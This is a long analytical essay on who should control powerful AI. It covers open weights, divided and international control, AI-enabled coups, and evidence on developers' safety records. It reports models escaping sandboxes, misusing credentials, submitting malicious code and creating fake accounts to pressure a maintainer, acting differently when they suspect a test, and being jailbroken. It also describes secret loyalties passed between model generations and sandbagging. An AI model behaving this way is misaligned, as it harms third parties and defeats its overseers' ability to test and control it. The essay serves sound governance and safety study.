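The claim about domination does not depend on the other two. Even if wide access did nothing for defence, the danger of domination would be greatest if restriction worked perfectly, because a few holders could then keep everyone else out permanently. To justify wide access, that danger still has to outweigh whatever harm malicious users would do. The claim may also support something less than access for everyone, since a few strong and independent holders might be enough to check one another.

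Equal access to a model's weights would not make people equally powerful. A company with a huge data centre can run a vast number of copies at once, while a school with one server could run only a few. Open weights let people use and study a model without anyone's permission, but a small country still could not match a company with millions of chips.

The claim about defence can also stand alone. If giving everyone a model would reduce successful attacks, that is a good reason to do it even if the developer is trustworthy and could keep the model secret. But the claim may be true of software and false of biology, so it cannot justify releasing every model. A hospital can use a model to look for flaws in its software without having the weights, so better defence is usually a reason to let more people use a model, but only sometimes a reason to publish its weights.

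If the other two claims are false, the failure of restriction is no reason to release anything. A developer who expects thieves to copy its model next year does not have to publish it today. But if restriction will eventually fail, governments should not count on permanent secrecy or take drastic measures to preserve it, such as monitoring every personal computer. Even a restriction that lasts only four months may be worth having if defenders use the time well.

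### Weights that nobody can recall

Howard is right that most people would use a powerful model well, but that doesn't make wide access safe if one person could use the model to start a pandemic. Education and the vote are poor comparisons, because a single malicious voter can do very little damage. A developer that discovers a danger after publishing a model cannot take the copies back, and Esvelt's experiment suggests that removing the safeguards costs little.

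Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a terrorist with a helpful model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make these harder to get, which would also help against terrorists who do not use AI. This is a strong reason to screen orders for synthetic DNA. But it supports publishing a model that could help make a pathogen only after the screening works, and Narayanan and Kapoor were still urging governments to improve it in 2026. They also concede that attackers, unlike hospitals and companies, do not have to wait for a large organisation to adopt new tools. How far extra defenders make up for extra attackers depends on the offence–defence balance.

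In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged another drawback of open releases, which would help society cope with ordinary AI but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advised governments to promote open releases cautiously and be ready to change course. A government can stop the next release, but it can do nothing about weights that people have already downloaded. Somebody must therefore test each model beforehand and have the power to block its release.

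Concentrated power may be as hard to undo as the publication of a model, as Howard warned. But a developer that withholds a model for six months can still publish it afterwards. This favours delay when the danger is unclear, unless the people holding the model could use those months to gain power that no one else could check.

Wide access would also not protect against a system that would escape any holder's control. Giving such a system to millions of people would give it millions of chances to escape. Toner says her argument does not cover this danger, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

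### Using a service without holding the weights

Most developers of frontier models keep the weights private but let almost anyone use the model through a service. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, check prompts and outputs, close suspicious accounts and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A model may be unable to recognise one fraudulent email, but a developer who sees an account produce thousands of them has more evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that closed models may be easier to monitor for this reason.

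A service therefore gives the public many of the benefits of AI and some protection against misuse, but it does much less to prevent domination. The developer can raise the price, change the model, read customers' requests or cut off a whole country. Its staff may have stronger unreleased models and versions with no safeguards. Howard feared that a company whose secret model handled most of the world's information could shape what people believe.

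Mozilla gives examples of people who needed a model of their own. A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. A company's service would not have met these needs, and no company can take the models away.

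Holding a model's weights does not make a user fully independent, though. The Pentagon ran Claude on systems where Anthropic could not monitor it or switch it off, but the Pentagon still depended on Anthropic for the next version. People who download an open model are in a similar position if they cannot afford to train its successor.

In *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (2023), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggested that the US government should build models for anyone to use. They accepted that public models might be worse than private ones but thought wider access would be worth it. Users would have an alternative to the companies' models that was subject to some political oversight. However, if the government kept the weights private, it would have the same power over users that a company has, and if it published them, it could not get them back.

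Amodei has proposed that citizens have a right to use AI as capable as the government's, which raises the same difficulty. A citizen in a dispute with the government would need the developer to keep the service running even if officials wanted it stopped, and would need a court that could make both the developer and the government comply.

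## The case for divided control

A right to powerful AI is of little use to a citizen if the government can ignore the court that upholds it. Constitutions have long addressed this problem by dividing power, and some people would do the same with powerful AI. They think nobody is fit to control it alone, but that several parties might control it safely if each could stop the others.

John Locke argued in 1689 that an absolute ruler leaves his subjects with no judge to appeal to when he wrongs them. He thought people were much worse off at the mercy of one man who commanded 100,000 others than of 100,000 separate men. James Madison offered a remedy in 1788 in Federalist No. 51, an essay supporting the proposed US Constitution. He wanted the officials in each branch of government to have the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches, so that ambition would "counteract ambition".

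Locke's tyrant depended on 100,000 men, any of whom might have refused an order. AI could give one person the same force without those men.

### The objection to a single winner

Some critics of a single dominant AI project compare it to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which promises its owner mastery over everyone else and corrupts even people who want to do good with it. They object partly on moral grounds. If one project could take over the world, everyone else would live as they pleased only for as long as the project allowed it. They would be unfree, like slaves with a kind master.

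The critics also doubt that the master would stay kind. Most people behave fairly well partly because they need the cooperation of others about as powerful as they are. Someone who no longer needs anyone loses that pressure, and that much power also attracts people who want it for bad reasons. This argument applies to a careful developer as much as to a careless one, so it also counts against trying to solve the problem by choosing the right winner.

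It does not settle whether to build the system, though. The critics accept that a single project might still be the best choice, because many competing developers may find it harder to agree on safety standards. They think several projects would be less worrying than one, provided the projects did not collude.

### A few dozen people in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes how sole control could arise without anyone planning it. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that three to nine months usually pass between a frontier model gaining an ability and the public learning about it. He expects companies to lengthen this gap as they approach AGI, because they will fear a public backlash, faster rivals and government intervention.

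A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the newest systems were trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is aligned. If they were right, they would have more power than any group in history.

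Secrecy may also shut out legislators without stopping spies. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, hid the work from Congress, partly for fear of losing funding, while Soviet spies kept Stalin informed. Kokotajlo expects an AI company to bring in the president early, because a president who already thinks of the project as a national secret will regard a whistleblower as a traitor.

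Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race worse. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, so he wants companies to publish what their best internal systems can do and explain to the public why they think the systems are safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers would be able to test those systems under close monitoring. The companies would keep the weights secure, which makes his proposal much safer against terrorists than open release.

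He concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions. A commenter on his essay goes further and argues that publicity would only change who was in the group, because the US government would take over any company that announced it was about to build superintelligence, and whoever chose the system's goals would still have all the power. The objection is strong if everything depends on one decision made within a few days. But if the transition takes many months, courts, legislatures and other countries could use what they had learned to intervene.

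### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed account of the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, which researches how the world should prepare for advanced AI. They describe three ways a handful of people, or even one person, could take over a country using AI that is better than the best human experts at things like weapons design, strategy and hacking.

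The simplest way for a leader to seize power with AI is to replace the people whose refusal now restrains leaders. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers. Established democracies seldom have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots that obeyed one person would remove this protection, and strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs. The leader might not need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. No one would have to plan the coup in advance. Davidson and colleagues imagine a government that rushes out military robots during a crisis, having trained them to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first.

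Another route is to build hidden loyalties into AI systems. A chief executive might replace the company's engineers with AI that obeyed only the chief executive, then order it to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation could pass the loyalty on to its successor until the armed forces were using systems that would pass every test and later turn on the government. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until they get a chance to act on them. But in 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought that building a secret loyalty into a leading model without anyone noticing would be very hard, because it took so much technical work. That obstacle shrinks as AI takes over the work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was the main reason progress had sped up so much since the summer.

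Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the best systems. They could use them to hack the army's robots, design new weapons or outmanoeuvre political opponents. Their systems may be only a few months ahead of the public's, but that could be an enormous advantage if AI is improving fast enough. The insiders could even tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests to hide what it could do from everyone else.

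Which route is open to someone depends on the job they already have:

| | Replacing people who might refuse | Hidden loyalties | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Can press for soldiers and officials to be replaced by AI that puts the leader's orders first | Would need help from inside a developer | Can demand it on grounds of national security |
| Company chief | Can replace the company's own staff, but does not command the army | Has the best opportunity, through control of training | Can use unreleased models, perhaps to build a private army |
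| General | Can use military AI that obeys a single commander | Would need help from inside a developer | May be one of the few people cleared to use the best hacking tools |

The table shows why moving AI from a company to the state would not remove the danger. A head of state has less opportunity than a chief executive to build a hidden loyalty into an AI system, but far more opportunity to fill the army with obedient machines. Nationalisation could give the same people both opportunities.

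All this is informed speculation about systems much stronger than those of 2025, and the first two routes also require governments and armies to rely heavily on AI. The more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 can't show how well soldiers would resist one carried out by machines. Dividing control also does little good if the system escapes everyone's control. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup leader might use a misaligned system to take power and then lose that power to the system.

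Among other countermeasures, they suggest that developers train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty in a model. Independent auditors would examine the training data and code as well as the finished model. Armies would use AI from several developers, and no single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup.

Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections. They hope some would survive because no one acting alone could remove them. For example, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service. This example looks weaker after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could punish the company and hire others that accepted the Pentagon's terms. Having several suppliers protects a government against one dishonest developer, but also makes it easier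 for the government to drop a developer that refuses its terms.

A better reason for hope is that many people who would seize power given an easy opportunity would not work hard to create one. A check can therefore help even if a determined leader could get round it. In the invented figures used earlier, a careful holder carried a 7% risk, five points of which came from having no outside check. If there is a 40% chance that the holder could override a check when it mattered, the check still removes three of those five points, and the total falls to 4%, within the 5% limit. If the chance is 80%, the total is 6%, which is over the limit even for a careful holder.

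### One Western project or several

The most obvious way to divide control is to have more than one developer. Some proposals would instead merge the leading Western companies' work into a single project. Hadshar and Davidson compare the two arrangements in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note from Forethought.

Merging the companies would reduce racing between them. The gain might be small, though, because regulation could slow them down without a merger, and competition sometimes helps safety by encouraging companies to expose each other's mistakes. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the West's chips might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal American work. It might also be politically difficult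 to stop a project whose official purpose was to beat China, however far ahead it was.

A merger of AI projects could also either improve or weaken security. Thieves would have one target instead of several, and the government would probably help guard it. But that target would be more valuable and would attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to keep model weights from terrorists and minor states than from China, which has the skill to keep trying and would have a stronger reason to.

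They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western rival with the expertise to notice that it was abusing its position. It would not have to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also probably work more closely with the government, which would make each less able to check the other. The project could license its models to many companies and accept legal limits on what it did with its money, but its leaders could reverse these policies, whereas a company that competes for customers has to keep selling its product to survive.

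Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good, mainly because nobody has explained what would stop a centralised project "from ignoring the checks and balances once it has ...".

I think the question of who controls powerful AI deserves a lot of weight, but having several companies does not fully answer it. Each company might still be controlled by one person, and the government might control them all through contracts and threats. The case against merging the companies is strongest if they can actually refuse the government and expose one another's wrongdoing. The best number of developers also depends on how likely each is to cause an accident, since every new developer adds to the risk.

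### Amodei's checks on companies and governments

Amodei accepts that there will be several developers and wants checks on both them and the state. As one check on the state, he suggests that judges or a legal review panel should control an "off switch" for fully autonomous weapons, that developers should train the weapons to recognise and obey legitimate oversight, or both.

If the court has to ask the army to turn the weapons off, a president who controls the army can ignore the court. It would be safer if the weapons stopped working unless the court kept renewing its permission, much as Buterin's AI chips would stop without weekly approval. A president would then have to defeat the mechanism rather than just ignore an order. But during a war, judges would be under huge pressure to approve every renewal, because refusing would disarm their own country.

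Training the weapons to obey legitimate oversight would make a switch unnecessary, but it would also make the developer part of the chain of command. A hidden loyalty trained into the weapons would defeat this safeguard completely. Even an honest developer would have to decide what the weapons should do if the president and the courts disagreed about what was legal, which is when the check would matter most.

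For companies, Amodei recommends stronger internal checks like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) raises a problem for any such check: a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. A board can normally enforce its decisions because the staff will follow whoever it appoints. If AI that obeys the old chief executive has replaced most of the staff, he or she may still control the company after the board dismisses them.

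In September 2026, Amodei added an outside check by committing Anthropic to admit embedded evaluators, who would report incidents and see whether the company kept its safety promises. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives, objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf also noted that Amodei had not delayed Anthropic's public share sale despite his concern about a commercial race.

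Karpf's point about penalties is right. An evaluator invited by a company can discover a danger and publish it, but cannot make the company stop, and the company can end the invitation. Amodei seems to accept part of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he reported that evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and he proposed a law that would provide for embedded evaluators, testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Under such a law, a company that threw out its evaluators would also be defying the state. The weak point would then be the government, which might want the company to go faster or might use the law against companies it disliked.

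### Oversight by several democracies

This may be why Amodei does not want a single government in charge either. The News International's *Dario Amodei reveals who he would trust with control over AI* (2026) reports that he worries a government acting alone might misuse AI as readily as any company. He was more comfortable with a combination of elected governments. He hesitated over "handing over" control to them, but favoured "some kind of joint governance".

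Under divided control, a leader who had captured one country's courts and army would still face other governments. Forethought adds that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so even if one did, most of the others would probably resist.

They might not be able to resist, however. In the coalition Amodei described in June, each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. If an American president told American developers to build an army of obedient robots, the other members could protest but would have no right to stop it. Joint governance would need something stronger, and Amodei did not say what in his September remarks.

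The allies do have one source of real power, because no country makes advanced chips by itself. The Netherlands, for example, could refuse to supply the machines that print the most advanced ones. But a refusal would take effect slowly, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. If AI could improve itself quickly on those chips, the shortage of new ones might come too late to help the allies.

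Control over data centres would work much faster, since a government can cut the power to a building on its own territory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across several democracies, while keeping the best AI available to many parties within each. This spreading would have to happen early, because a country with a long lead and most of the computing power at home would have little reason to give up either.

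### An international project

A joint project would go further than oversight, because several governments would own the system together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty based on Intelsat, the organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members could train very large models outside the project only with its permission.

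The proposal divides control in several ways:

- The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone.
- Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to put on its goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.
- Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.
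- Each founding government would have access to a kill switch for the data centres.
- Each would also hold part of the encrypted weights, so that no country could decrypt the stored model alone.

The draft treaty's voting rules could let the United States pass major decisions alone. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15%, which together make just over two-thirds. Another 10% is reserved for countries in good standing, and countries and companies that join later could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no votes. If companies bought all of that 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is more than the two-thirds needed for major decisions. Requiring six of the nine founders to agree would prevent this, but that requirement appears only in the proposal's summary. Anyone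 who wanted to use this design would need to add it to the treaty.

The physical checks matter more, because a government willing to break the treaty would also ignore its voting rules. Splitting the weights protects the stored copy, but the data centre must reassemble them to run the model, and half the computing power would be on American soil. The kill switches are therefore the strongest protection, as long as the host country can't disconnect them. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept them. A milder version would let each founder destroy only the chips it owned, but then the Americans could continue with their own.

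The project might also lose its monopoly. The draft requires permission only for models that take more than 10^27 operations to train. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling by about two-thirds a year, so developers outside the project could eventually match its earlier models while staying under the limit. The draft allows the project to lower the limit, but the project would then have to inspect many more data centres.

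A successful international project might still become a world government. *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI quickly led to superintelligence, whoever controlled it might be able to disarm every other country. A private company is the least likely to gain that power because its own government could take it over first. Other countries might restrain a single government by threatening war or cutting off its supply of chips. They would find it harder to restrain an alliance that had the strongest armies and the whole chip supply chain. A joint project therefore gives up some of the checks that countries now place on each other and relies more on checks between its members.

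Forethought prefers a project run by a group of democracies to one run by the whole world, partly because the United States would probably never agree to a global project. It also cites surveys in which 64% of people across 24 countries called rule by a strong leader or the military a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. The surveys are some evidence of how voters in those countries would respond to a would-be dictator, but little evidence of what their governments would do with power over foreigners. Countries outside the project would get a share of the profits and a promise that the project would respect their sovereignty, but they could not enforce that promise if the project became as powerful as Forethought fears.

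The arrangement would be temporary, and members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought argues that people will design better institutions once they understand the technology and have AI to help them. But by then the members might be negotiating with a project that no longer needed their money, chips or soldiers.

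## Evidence on whether the danger depends on the holder

Anthropic's founders thought that careful developers would build safer AI than careless ones, while Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would escape any developer who used current methods. Nobody can test either view on a superintelligence, but researchers have measured how often current models break rules, how easily people can misuse them, how their holders deal with accidents, and what people do when they get power.

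### Successive models from one developer

AI agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside. The company deliberately weakens the sandbox, gives the model a routine task, and leaves something outside that would help with the task.

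杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, adds that the test has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress urgency or tell the model to search for something, but they never tell it to leave the sandbox and never give it permission to use anything outside. The models run without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products.

The newest models used resources from outside the sandbox much less often than their predecessors. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. Anthropic also counted the more serious cases, in which a model used outside resources without reasonable authorisation. According to 杨, that happened in 25.8% of scenarios with Mythos 5,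 12.7% with Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% with Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 family. These newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios.

Anthropic made two versions of Mythos, one of which used outside resources at more than twelve times the rate of the other. This is evidence that a developer can change a current model's bad behaviour. Anthropic's researchers think that training the models to respect boundaries contributed to the improvement, but that other causes remain to be found. A developer that does not fully understand why one model improved can't be sure the next one will.

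In the same test, the danger depended heavily on how the holder ran the model. Anthropic described the sandbox and its rules to the model, gave it a tool for reporting weaknesses, and checked each action before it ran. With all three precautions in place, the rate of serious cases fell from 25.8% to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. A careful holder of a badly behaved model might therefore be safer than a careless holder of a well-behaved one. Anthropic warns that these rates come from artificial tests and don't measure how likely an escape is in ordinary use.

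Newer models are not better in every way either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 misused outside resources half as often as Mythos 5 but was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of previous Sonnet models.

### Models that suspect a test

A model might behave well in a test because it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. UK AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

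This weakens the sandbox result. Suppose the model also suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios and behaved perfectly in all of them. To produce an overall rate of 3.1%, it would have to misbehave in 3.1/4, or about 78%, of the remaining scenarios. If suspicion made no difference, the rate would be 3.1% whether or not the model suspected a test. The sandbox test alone cannot distinguish between these two cases, although the first model would be far more dangerous in real work.

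The 78% figure is an extreme case. A model can mention that it might be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would have. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, suspicion of being tested changed the model's behaviour.

Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had nearly the same rate, yet Mythos 5.1 seriously misused outside resources at least eight times as often. This suggests that growing awareness of tests does not fully explain the improvement. The evidence is weak, though, because the audits and the sandbox test used different scenarios, and awareness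 may not affect every model in the same way.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because they were trained better or because they recognized they were being tested.

Monitoring models in real use would help settle this, but that is also becoming harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

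### Similar accidents under three holders

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both got into other organisations' systems during tests. UK AISI had a similar accident, although it doesn't compete with those companies. Commercial pressure might therefore explain the companies' accidents, but probably not UK AISI's.

In July 2026 UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious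 code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

Three holders with different motives therefore let agents reach real targets during security tests, but they made different mistakes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. In Anthropic's cases, an outside partner had left the internet connected by mistake, and Claude had been told there was no connection. Anthropic and UK AISI could have prevented their accidents by cutting the connection. OpenAI had a harder problem, and more holders will face it as models get better at finding unknown flaws.

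UK AISI also investigated whether the fault lay in Mythos 5 alone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said the attack would harm real people. These problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

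Developers with different owners and policies have produced models with the same kind of fault, which supports part of the argument that the builder does not matter. The evidence does not support the claim that these models are equally dangerous. It also does not show that any of them had a lasting aim of its own, since they were trying to complete the exercise.

The institute responded much as a careful company might. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work.

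### Safeguards and safety ratings

Developers differ more clearly in how well they prevent misuse. UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says testers could bypass every system's protections in some way, but the quality of protection varied across companies. Between successive generations of one model, the time testers needed to find a general way around its safety rules rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase.

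*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with leading American ones. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task.

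The differences are large, but they concern one Chinese company's models from 2025, and the American government has an interest in making American models look good. DeepSeek also publishes its weights, so users could have removed stronger safeguards anyway. The results show that DeepSeek's safeguards were poor, but provide little evidence about how a Chinese government project would guard a secret model.

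Independent ratings cover more companies. The Future of Life Institute asked eight experts to grade eight developers for the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, on 35 indicators in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Earlier that year SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored five of the same companies on how well they managed risk.

| Developer | *AI Safety Index* grade (an A is worth 4.0) | SaferAI score |
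|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | 20% |
| xAI | D (1.17) | 18% |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | – |
| Meta | D (1.10) | 22% |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | – |

Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest in both ratings, but the ratings differ on the other companies. Google DeepMind is almost a full grade above Meta in the index and slightly below it in SaferAI's scores. The gap between American and Chinese companies is smaller than one might infer from the CAISI figures, since xAI and Meta scored about the same as Z.ai and DeepSeek.

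No company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems at or beyond human level. On these grades, the developers differ a good deal in managing present risks but very little in readiness for superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so it may judge such plans harshly, although outside experts did the grading.

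Ratings like these are based mostly on companies' policies and disclosure, which are an imperfect guide to how their models will behave. Anthropic came first in both, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI each found Anthropic's Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested.

### How well careful developers judge themselves

The case for trusting careful developers depends partly on whether they notice when they have become dangerous. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's changes: frontier training now runs with no live internet connection, the strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of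 an order to halt.

The pause shows that a company in a close race will sometimes stop work at its own expense. But it came two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and a month after it announced an earlier two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's earlier precautions were evidently not enough, and it corrected itself only after another of its models had reached the internet.

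Anthropic's own publications show several misjudgements. Its first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff noticed the gap while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and then found a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In its August risk report, the company also disclosed that for eleven months it had not noticed a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

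METR has also disagreed with Anthropic about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because Anthropic's promise to delay a model while the company is well ahead depends partly on whether progress has accelerated dramatically. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February report had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research. In August, Anthropic reported that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR concluded in November that the August report had understated the acceleration.

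*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's own estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The central figure is still below two, and METR was assessing October rather than August, so the numbers alone do not show a large mistake. Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the estimate should have led Anthropic to treat Mythos 5.2 as reaching its threshold for automated research. On 10 November the company said in a filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

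Most of these errors made Anthropic look safer than it was, as one would expect if self-interest affects a company's judgement. But Anthropic publishes long risk reports and shares its transcripts, which makes its errors easier for outsiders to find, so this record doesn't show that it judges itself less accurately than its rivals judge themselves.

Even the outside checks depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal report, and that Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing from that review, but when METR published its estimate of the acceleration, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

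### Whether power changes people

Those who object to any single winner expect great power to corrupt even a well-meaning one. The most famous evidence for this is poor. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University, and he ended the experiment after six days because some guards had become abusive. Thibault Le Texier later searched the experiment's archives and found that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners (*Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, 2019). When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar prison with the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew the guards (*Rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, 2006).

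Another well-known finding failed a larger test. In *Power Posing*, a study of 42 people, Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010) reported that standing or sitting in an expansive posture for two minutes raised testosterone and made people more willing to take risks. Ranehill, Dreber and colleagues (2015) tested this with 200 people in *Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing*. Participants said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and behaviour did not change.

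Better evidence comes from experiments that give people real power over money. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, let participants acting as leaders divide payments between themselves and their followers. Leaders could enrich themselves by choosing options that left the group as a whole worse off. In an experiment with 478 people, leaders did this more when they had more followers or more options to choose from. A second experiment, with 240 people, followed leaders over time. Those who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

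These games had tiny stakes compared with control of a superintelligence, so they are no basis for estimating how likely a chief executive is to become a tyrant. But they are evidence against relying on a holder's good character. They also suggest that part of the danger comes from having discretion, which outsiders can limit without finding a better person to hold the power.

### How far institutions restrain leaders

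*Do Leaders Matter?* (Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, 2005) tests whether a country's leader affects its economic growth. Countries usually change leaders for reasons connected with how the country is doing, which makes the leader's influence hard to isolate, so Jones and Olken looked at leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Growth often changed after these deaths, and the effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders faced fewer constraints. So institutions can reduce how much depends on who is in charge. Jones and Olken measured growth rather than abuse of power, but a system that limits a leader's effect on the economy may also limit the harm a bad leader can do.

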